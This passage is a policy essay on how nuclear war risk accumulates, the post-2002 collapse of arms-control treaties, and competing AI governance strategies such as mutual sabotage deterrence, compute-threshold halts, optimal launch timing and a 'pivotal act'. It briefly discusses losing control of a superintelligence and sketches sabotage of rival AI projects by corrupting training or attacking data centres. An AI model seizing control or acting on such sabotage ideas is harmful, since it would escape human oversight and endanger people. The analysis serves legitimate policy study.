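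A falling risk behaves differently. Suppose it starts at 1 percent and shrinks by about 3.4 percent of itself each year, so that it halves every 20 years. All the annual risks, added up for ever, then come to a finite number:

sum of annual risks = starting risk / yearly reduction = 0.01 / 0.034 ≈ 0.29

The chance of never having a nuclear war is about e^(−0.29), or 75 percent. Nearly all the danger falls in the first century.

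| Annual risk | No war in 100 years | No war in 300 years | No war ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 74% | 0% |
| 1%, halving every 20 years | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1%, halving every 50 years | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| 1%, halving every 100 years | 48% | 28% | 23% |

*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) works out the general rule. If the risk falls by the same proportion every year, the probability that a war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. If that proportion itself shrinks at a constant rate, the probability goes to 1. For example, a risk of 1 percent might fall by half in the first 20 years, by a quarter in the next 20, then by an eighth, and so on. It would keep falling but never drop below about 0.3 percent, so a war would eventually happen.

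Safety work could easily follow that pattern, because people tend to fix the easiest problems first. The total annual risk also can't fall below the risk from any single route to war that persists. If crises continued to carry a 0.2 percent chance of nuclear war each year, the chance of avoiding one for 300 years could not exceed 55 percent, even if engineers eliminated accidents.

These figures are based on a known risk, but the actual risk is unknown. Laplace's rule, which averages over every possible constant risk, gives a chance of 82/(82 + m) that m more quiet years will follow the first 81. That is 45 percent for another century and 21 percent for three, compared with 30 and 3 percent if the risk were known to be 1.2 percent a year. The long-run chances are higher under Laplace's rule because the risk may have been tiny all along, but they still fall towards zero as m grows.

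### A time of perils

Some writers think humanity could escape this arithmetic by surviving a limited period of high danger. The astronomer Carl Sagan called it the "time of perils". In 1994, he imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some limit what they may do and survive, while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if it acted wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes both and points out that the danger must be higher now than it will be later, and that people must be able to do something about it, for this view to hold.

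In *On What Matters*, Parfit (2017) suggested that our descendants could "end these risks by spreading through this galaxy". He was not thinking mainly of nuclear war, which he said in a 2015 talk would probably not end human history.

*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) makes the fullest case that the present level of risk is unsustainable. Ord thinks humanity will very likely lose its future unless it protects itself decisively within a few centuries. His opening example is the submarine B-59, and he repeats the doubtful account that Arkhipov vetoed the launch of its nuclear torpedo.

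In *The Precipice*, quoted at length in *What is existential security?*, Ord's goal is a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low", though not necessarily zero. He compares the total risk over all time to a budget that each generation should spend sparingly. If the risk were 1 percent a century and each century cut it by a tenth, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. He thinks continuing to reduce the risk might not take ever-increasing effort, because institutions and knowledge built now would also protect later centuries, and there may be a limited number of dangerous technologies left to invent.

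By the definitions used here, Ord's safe state is a managed risk that keeps falling, and Parfit's is an endpoint. Ord also counts only catastrophes that destroy humanity's long-term potential. A world could meet his standard and still fight a nuclear war every few centuries, as long as people recovered each time.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that these writers assume the risk will later fall without showing why. They think the risk is high today because new technology has given people unprecedented destructive power. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning might suggest that the risk will rise.

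He uses a simple model to show how much depends on this. Let r be the risk of extinction in each dangerous century, N the number of such centuries, and S the value of the safe future that follows. If somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, the main part of the benefit is

benefit ≈ f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

If the risk of extinction, r, is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 extra centuries of human life. If the later risk is 1 percent a century, the same cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth 0.1 centuries, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

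Thorstad then considers three reasons to expect safety. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, an argument he thinks lacks detail. He calculates that even a perfectly united world would care at most twenty times as much about human survival as a country with 5 percent of the world's people does now.

The second is economic growth. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger when the worst risks come from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but in practice each country would rather leave the cost to others.

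The third reason is space settlement, which would protect humanity against asteroids but much less against dangers people create. A colony on Mars, for example, might survive a nuclear war on Earth but would not prevent one. Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that humans, like other species, are more likely to survive if they are spread widely. Thorstad accepts that settling many star systems might protect our distant descendants, but this would take millennia.

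He leaves aside the further argument that artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage such risks. He thinks it raises too many questions for one paper.

Thorstad is right that somebody has to explain how the risk would fall and why it would stay low, but he does not show that this can't happen. Nuclear history is a small test, since people have been trying to lower this risk for decades. Some of their achievements have lasted well. For example, engineers are unlikely to forget how to build a warhead that survives a fire without exploding. But treaties last only as long as governments want to keep them, and governments have been abandoning them since 2002.

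### The treaties that ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, saying it needed defences against smaller states with missiles. The next day, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. Russia has since fired the Oreshnik, a missile with a range the treaty banned, at Ukraine. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

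That left New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's forces up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States and Russia had already used the one extension it allowed. President Putin had offered to keep respecting the treaty's main limits for a year. Two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of an informal deal to stay within those limits for six months, without inspections or agreed definitions. If there was such a deal, it never became a firm commitment. President Trump turned down Putin's offer, and no negotiations had begun by December,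 according to Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

Lewis would not be surprised if American submarines started carrying more warheads. Each has 24 missile tubes, four of which the navy disabled under the treaty, though it can apparently reverse this. Without inspections, Russian planners can't check how many warheads a submarine carries, so they have a reason to assume it carries as many as it can.

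China was never party to these limits. Its arsenal has grown from about 350 warheads in 2021 to 620, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. This growth doesn't necessarily make war more likely, because a larger force is harder to destroy in a first strike, but it makes new limits much harder to agree on. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wanted as many as the United States, both could have what they wanted only if China had none.

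### Two meetings in 2026

The members of the NPT ended their review conference on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that a major obstacle was a sentence, which the United States insisted on, stating that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants. The 2015 conference had failed over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference over the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that Russia had occupied.

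The delegates' cuts to the draft are more revealing than the quarrel over Iran. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first version called for a successor to New START and a halt to producing fissile material for weapons. It also included the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. All three were gone by the fourth revision. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments. Most other members managed to keep a passage supporting the ban on nuclear tests.

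The failure is weak evidence that war has become more likely. The treaty remains in force, and review conferences also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the 1985 conference succeeded even though arsenals were close to their peak, because Washington and Moscow chose to cooperate. The greater danger is that repeated failure will lead countries without nuclear weapons to see the bargain as broken and reconsider their pledge not to acquire them.

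On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a short declaration. In the last of its four points, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They set no limits on weapons and no date for the dialogue to begin. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals.

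*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces the sentence about nuclear war to Reagan and Gorbachev, who agreed on it in November 1985 and signed the INF Treaty two years later. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, and within two months Russia had invaded Ukraine and was making nuclear threats. We can therefore infer very little from its reappearance about what will follow. The promise of dialogue isn't new either, since the same five powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. But this was the three leaders' first summit together, and their officials may yet produce something more definite.

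### Whether the risk can stay low without treaties

Defenders of deterrence can reply that second-strike forces, not treaties, kept the peace, and that those forces remain. The superpowers have also lived without binding limits on long-range weapons before, because the SALT I freeze ran out in 1977 and SALT II never took effect. Lewis credits this point to Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START and dislikes the claim that 2026 is the first such gap since 1972.

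The earlier gap supports the reply quite well. Both sides mostly kept to SALT II informally until 1986, through some of the worst years of the Cold War. From then until START I took effect in 1994, they had no agreed ceiling on these weapons, and their arsenals shrank. Much of that reduction was due to Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War, so it is a poor guide to 2026. The informal restraint of the early 1980s is a closer comparison, although the ABM Treaty was still in force then.

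Some of the less famous agreements have also survived. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Launch notices and the hotline deal directly with the danger of a misread warning, so they may do more to prevent a war than a limit on warheads. For the same reason, the loss of the INF Treaty, which had lengthened warning times, is more worrying than the loss of New START.

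Another reply is that the danger has risen and fallen before. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline and the test ban within a year, and the superpowers signed the INF Treaty four years after the scares of 1983. Anyone who expected the danger to keep rising in 1983, or to keep falling in 1991, would soon have been wrong.

This is a good argument against despair, but it doesn't show that the risk can be managed indefinitely. If the annual risk swings between 0.2 and 1.8 percent and spends equal time at each, the chance of 300 years without nuclear war is still about 5 percent. The average has to fall, which in practice means each bad period has to be less dangerous than the one before.

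A single severe crisis can substantially lower the chance of lasting peace. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, as saying of possible Russian nuclear use in Ukraine that nothing was more serious, even if the probability only "went from 5 to 15 per cent". He was speaking hypothetically, and about any nuclear use rather than nuclear war specifically. But a crisis with a 15 percent chance of nuclear war would cut the 75 percent chance of lasting peace in the table to about 63 percent.

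The worst moments may have become less dangerous. In 1962, American ships dropped practice charges on a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo. The scares of 1983 involved no fighting between the superpowers, and NATO and Russian forces have not fought each other over Ukraine. Three episodes are too few to establish a trend, and none of them involved India, Pakistan or China. The annual risk probably fell between the mid-1980s and about 2000 and has risen since, though nobody can measure by how much.

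### What would show the direction

New estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war would be a poor guide to whether it is rising or falling. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* suggests that analysts may differ simply because different scenarios are prominent in their minds. Asking the same experts the same question every few years would be more useful, since a change in their answers would be easier to interpret.

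Crises are probably the best indicator of whether the annual risk is falling. If nuclear-armed states clash less often, or stop sooner when they do, the risk is falling even if their arsenals are growing. The time leaders have to check a warning matters nearly as much. They would have more time if the United States and Russia took some of their missiles off alert, and less if either side stationed more intermediate-range missiles in Europe.

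The first sign to watch in warhead numbers would be whether the United States or Russia deploys more than 1,550, and whether either still publishes a figure. Arms Control Today proposes that all five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. A freeze would be a clear improvement if inspectors could check it, and a weaker one otherwise. A full-scale nuclear test by the United States, Russia or China would be a sign of growing danger, because the others would probably follow. So would another country leaving the NPT before its next review conference in 2031.

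The dialogue promised at Shenzhen is an early test. The three governments could agree to notify one another of missile launches. They would give up very little by doing so, and China would not have to accept a ceiling on warheads. If they can't manage that within a year or two, limits on warheads are a long way off. If they do, the next serious crisis over Taiwan or Ukraine will show whether they keep sending the notices when relations are at their worst.

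## AI strategies that buy time and those that seek an end

New START limited nuclear arsenals for fifteen years and then lapsed with no successor. People who plan for superintelligence disagree about whether to accept similar temporary limits, use the time to finish a particular piece of research, or try to end the danger outright.

AI strategists fear above all that developers might lose control of a superintelligence, or that one government might keep control of it and dominate everyone else. At present, training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Because inspectors can count chips, unlike ideas, many proposals try to limit compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model.

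### What the time is for

A standing truce holds off the danger for as long as the parties keep it up, while a pause with an exit lasts until people have reduced the danger, for example by solving alignment (getting a powerful AI to reliably do what people want).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a truce has a 3 percent chance of breaking down each year, and that when it does, somebody soon builds superintelligence, with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. If nobody does safety research in the meantime, the cumulative risk of catastrophe is 23 percent after 20 years and keeps rising towards 50 percent, so the truce delays catastrophe without making it less likely in the end.

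Now suppose that research halves the danger every ten years, which is a reduction of about 7 percent a year. Then

cumulative risk ≈ starting danger × f / (f + r)

where f is the yearly chance of a breakdown and r is the yearly rate at which research reduces the danger. This comes to about 15 percent, however long the truce lasts. The truce is no stronger than before, but people are better prepared when it fails. Postponement still has some value without research, since people get to live out the extra years.

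### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an AI version of nuclear deterrence. They argue that a government watching a rival race towards superintelligence would fear for its survival, whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. The government would therefore sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage should discourage the rival from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes the position of the United States and China.

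Sabotage could begin with spying on developers' messages. Hackers or insiders might then quietly corrupt the training process, so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. If that failed, a government could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and saboteurs could attack it during construction.

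Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would have to work to maintain the standoff, though without long treaty negotiations. Governments should make clear what would provoke an attack, build their data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They should also allow inspections, so that a rival can tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. Separately, governments should track AI chips and guard the most dangerous models to keep both from terrorists.

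The standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". Hendrycks and colleagues hope growing wealth will ease relations between the powers. Several countries could then jointly supervise a slow "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their successors. They think running this process at full speed would probably end in a loss of control. They want governments to limit the risk to about what the physicist Arthur Compton accepted for the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

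That is a way for the standoff to end, but mutual threats do little to bring it about. Friendlier relations have to come from something other than threats, and nobody can yet measure the risk of losing control to anything like three in a million. Without a research programme to show when it is safe to proceed, MAIM is closer to an indefinite truce that its designers hope will end.

### Resilience

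Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. For example, an AI may design a drug in days, but the drug still has to go through clinical trials. They think the useful question is how to make the trials faster and better.

Their strategy is to reform institutions and make society better able to withstand misuse, accidents and disruption. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object when protecting the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

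This strategy manages AI's dangers indefinitely, and its supporters would not see that as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. Societies made those technologies tolerably safe by continuing to adapt, and nobody expects that work to end.

The approach suits dangers such as fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, which happen often enough for people to learn from them, much better than it suits a single irreversible catastrophe. Critics also point out that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defenders would win eventually, attackers may get the new tools first.

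If AI could take over AI research, institutions would have far less time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether it can. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, the case for slowing down will become stronger, even on the team's own view of how society adapts.

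### A halt with conditions attached

The most detailed pause with an exit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think developers are not on course to solve alignment in time. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify stopping. Their draft agreement sorts training runs by the number of calculations they use:

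- above 10^24 operations, training is illegal
- between 10^22 and 10^24, it needs approval and monitoring
- below 10^22, anybody may train a model freely

People could go on using existing AI, and developers could go on building specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of recent years, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. If each did 10^15 useful operations a second, they would take about two years to reach the banned level.

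The agreement would also ban some research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They propose it because better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anybody could train it without approval. Limits on chips alone would therefore become less effective over time. Inspectors would interview researchers, of whom only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills, and governments would encourage whistleblowers.

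Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would buy only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped without making others stop, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose that the two governments lead a council to enforce the halt everywhere, first through export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt a forbidden project.

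As a last resort, this agreement relies on much the same attacks as MAIM. But under MAIM each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, while the agreement sets the limit in advance and gives inspectors a way to show that nobody has exceeded it. That should make mistaken attacks less likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues object to a voluntary moratorium because nobody could verify it and because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. The MIRI plan answers the first objection fairly well, since most of it consists of verification and enforcement, but it doesn't answer the second. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign, and they propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

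The halt could last decades. Suggested conditions for ending it include an alignment field with several years of success, wide agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

These conditions give researchers something to work toward during the halt, but they could be harder to meet than they appear. Researchers would have to build their record on fairly weak systems, because stronger ones would be illegal. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable AI. Success with today's models might therefore leave governments unsure whether it is safe to end the halt, and an unsure council will tend to extend it.

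The halt could also end suddenly. The chips would still exist, so a government that left the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the time needed to a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues instead propose keeping the chips and monitoring them.

Other proposals focus on how to enforce limits on AI training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" for temporarily halting training above a compute threshold. Chips could have built-in limits on the total calculations they perform, or stop working unless an authority renewed their licence. A global register would record who owned the chips, and governments could limit how many chips companies made. An expert panel would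 lower the threshold as training became more efficient. These controls could enforce either a one-year pause or a permanent ban, so adopting them would not determine what a pause is meant to achieve.

### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that delay does increasing harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The patient could wait for a safer operation but might die first.

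In his basic model, people today have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5 percent of them die each year. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. Let p be the chance of catastrophe at launch, r the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it, and m and M the yearly death rates after and before a successful launch. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that waiting is worthwhile as long as

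p × r > M × (1 − p) − m

If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting initially reduces it at a rate of about 2.1 percentage points a year. But 2.5 percent of people die each year, and four fifths of them would have lived to benefit from a launch now. After a small adjustment for deaths that would happen anyway, the loss from waiting is about 1.9 points a year. The gain is slightly larger, so the best choice is to wait 8.1 months, by which time the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent.

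The best delay depends heavily on the starting risk and the rate of progress in safety research. If the risk starts at 50 percent and still falls by a tenth a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If research makes no progress, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching at once even when the risk is 95 percent. In this model, a standing truce that produces no safety research is worse than no truce in all but the most extreme case.

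Bostrom's result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that success would extend lives enormously. His simplest comparison, between launching now and never launching, favours launching at any risk up to 97 percent, but that limit would fall to 33 percent if success gave people only 20 extra years. The second is that only people alive today count. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations for later work.

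Counting future generations could make the best delay much longer. Suppose the aim is to give humanity the best chance of a long future, and the only drawback of waiting is a 0.1 percent chance each year, an invented figure, that something other than AI destroys humanity first. With the same 20 percent starting risk and the same research progress, the best delay is then about 29 years instead of 8 months. People who agree about the technology may therefore disagree about how long to pause because they disagree about whose lives to count.

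Bostrom also disagrees with the MIRI plan about when a pause should come. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a powerful system, when they can test the system itself. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months and fairly quick for another year, then slow down. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it widely. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains such a system, because it might be able to cause a catastrophe or speed up AI research as soon as people run it.

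The disagreement depends on whether people can safely study an AI powerful enough to be worth studying. Bostrom's pause begins too late if such an AI is already too dangerous to study. But if people can study it safely, and work on weaker systems teaches them little, an early halt could take decades and improve safety only slightly.

Bostrom also worries that a pause meant to end could become a permanent ban. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they will have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and their successors will then have the same reasons. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead for extra safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But leads are currently only a few months, which is very little time to solve a hard problem.

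### One decisive act

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that somebody would have to stop every other developer from building a dangerous AI, and that the first developer whose AI could do this should use it. He called this a "pivotal act". The AI would need to be powerful but limited, because a system built for one task should be easier to make safe than a general superintelligence. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He said he did not advocate that, and meant it to show roughly how powerful the act would have to be.

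A strategy in which one developer prevents the others from going further is attractive because it needs no one else's agreement, so there is no treaty that could collapse. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the hope that the United States could use its brief monopoly on nuclear weapons to make that monopoly permanent.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, criticised the aim the same year. He argued that a company planning to take control of everyone else's computers would alarm other developers and governments, making them less willing to cooperate on safety, and would struggle to keep its own staff's trust. He thought developers should instead help the outside world understand the danger, so that legitimate institutions could impose the controls.

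Critch's objection is persuasive because the plan could cause trouble long before anyone could carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about a proposed American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Satellites could easily spot the site, and China would have a strong reason to attack it before the project succeeded. A private company would be even easier to attack.

Even a successful act might not end the danger. If it destroyed the chips but left the factories and the knowledge, people could make more chips, and somebody would have to act again or keep watch indefinitely. In that case the act would buy time, and its value would depend on what people did with that time.

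Yudkowsky has since emphasized a treaty. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares proposed a treaty of unlimited duration in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but still seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest using the delay to produce genetically engineered geniuses who could manage the transition safely. This pause would have a research goal, though an unusual one, because it aims to improve the researchers first.

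### A Baruch Plan for AI

Rufo Guerreschi, who founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in 2024, wants the United States and China to lead a treaty modelled on the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946. His campaign tries to reach about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump, and uses the fact that Baruch presented his plan on the day Trump was born. Guerreschi lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among those who have suggested the model, though neither belongs to the coalition.

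Guerreschi asks for a treaty that would prevent superintelligence and serious misuse while reducing the concentration of power and wealth. Other versions would assign development to a single international project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. As with the Atomic Development Authority, this would make inspection simpler, because any large training run outside the project would break the rules, whatever its purpose.

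Having only one developer would end the race, and the race is one of the main reasons to take risks with safety. It would not solve alignment. The developer would still have to decide when its own system was safe enough to build, and outsiders would have to trust whoever was in charge. Until the developer succeeded in building a safe AI, the danger would have to be managed. After that, the AI might help prevent anyone from building a dangerous one, which could end the danger.

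Hendrycks and colleagues say that policymakers have shown less interest in this idea than in a national project. Yet the standoff they describe ends with several countries supervising development, and Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project among the conditions for ending the halt they propose. Supporters of very different plans therefore expect a similar last step, but they disagree about what would make rival governments willing to take it and how much research has to come first.

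### The nuclear precedents each side uses

| Proposal | Precedent | What its supporters take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mutual assured destruction, the ABM Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty | Rivals can stay vulnerable to each other on purpose, and let each other look |
| Scher and colleagues | Secrecy rules for nuclear research, action against states that break non-proliferation agreements | Governments can restrict dangerous research and stop violators |
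| Al Ramiah and colleagues | The NPT and IAEA inspections | An agreement can work by controlling a scarce physical input |
| Guerreschi | The Baruch Plan | A bold treaty can become official American policy, and its failure is costly |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium when they discuss terrorism. They class the Baruch Plan, along with pausing AI, as a "high control" approach and prefer the IAEA as a middle course. They cite Russell's call to threaten the Soviet Union as a warning of what governments may consider when they fear a rival's monopoly, though the standoff they describe depends on governments being ready to attack out of that same fear.

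## Where the nuclear comparison holds for AI and where it fails

Several features of nuclear weapons helped governments limit the danger. Bombs need a scarce material, they do nothing until somebody uses them, and their design changed slowly after the 1960s. Only a few states built them, and after Hiroshima nobody doubted what they could do. Plans based on nuclear history will suit AI only as far as AI shares these features.

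*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. Researchers consistently point to large differences between the two technologies. Hatz thinks the comparison is useful anyway, partly because it helps to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues instead that thinking about AI in nuclear terms inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

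### Fissile material and computing power

Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, and the amount needed hardly changes. Compute is the closest AI equivalent, since the best chips are expensive and come from a few suppliers. Baker, cited in Hatz's review, argues that verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than verifying a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on chips.

Unlike uranium, chips aren't radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. The models trained on them can also be copied, so a thief who copies one can run it wherever there are enough chips, rather than having a single weapon as with a stolen bomb.

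The compute needed for a given level of ability also falls quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They assume that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each trained by one method at several sizes. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Depending on which family they used, the answer ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50, so six is only a central guess. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year in total, which would make algorithms responsible for slightly more than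 half of the progress.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributes even more of the growth in capabilities to algorithms. Its chief science officer wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

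Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, explained what this means for regulation, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic once supported 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June it has recommended 10^25 because the higher threshold excludes some capable models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the company's figures easier to believe.

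If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the time until a hundredth of the compute is enough is

years = log(100) / log(g)

Scher and colleagues, whose halt has its two limits at 10^24 and 10^22 operations, assumed that g is about 3.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until 10^22 operations can do what 10^24 did |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years |

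This makes their unpopular ban on some AI research look more necessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that without the ban, inspectors would have to watch more and more hardware to detect the same capability. Nuclear inspectors have never had this problem. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen sixfold each year, the 8 kilograms in a first bomb would have shrunk to 37 grams in three years.

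Compute still matters. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Even a company whose individual training runs are fairly small needs enormous numbers of chips to run experiments and serve customers.

Small projects may also gain less from new algorithms than the averages suggest. An earlier estimate put the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from those years in small experiments and found that they accounted for a factor of less than 10. They estimate that other innovations in the literature add less than another factor of 10. One explanation, discussed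 by Davidson (2026) in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, is that many innovations help much more in large training runs. If so, a secret project with few chips would fall further behind than the table implies, and counting chips would remain worthwhile for longer.

Kaplan's figures set off a short online argument about compute agreements in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The first writer feared that unmonitored chips might already be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, and guessed that matching Anthropic's flagship model from earlier in 2026 would still take about 10^26 operations even with the newest methods. A third writer concluded that secret projects would be easier than expected, so a pause could not last as long. That seems right, because an agreement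 can work for a few years even if it can't last for decades.

Inspectors could also count all of a developer's computing, not just its largest training run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, Anthropic could hide about $600 million worth each quarter, more than it spent in all of 2023.

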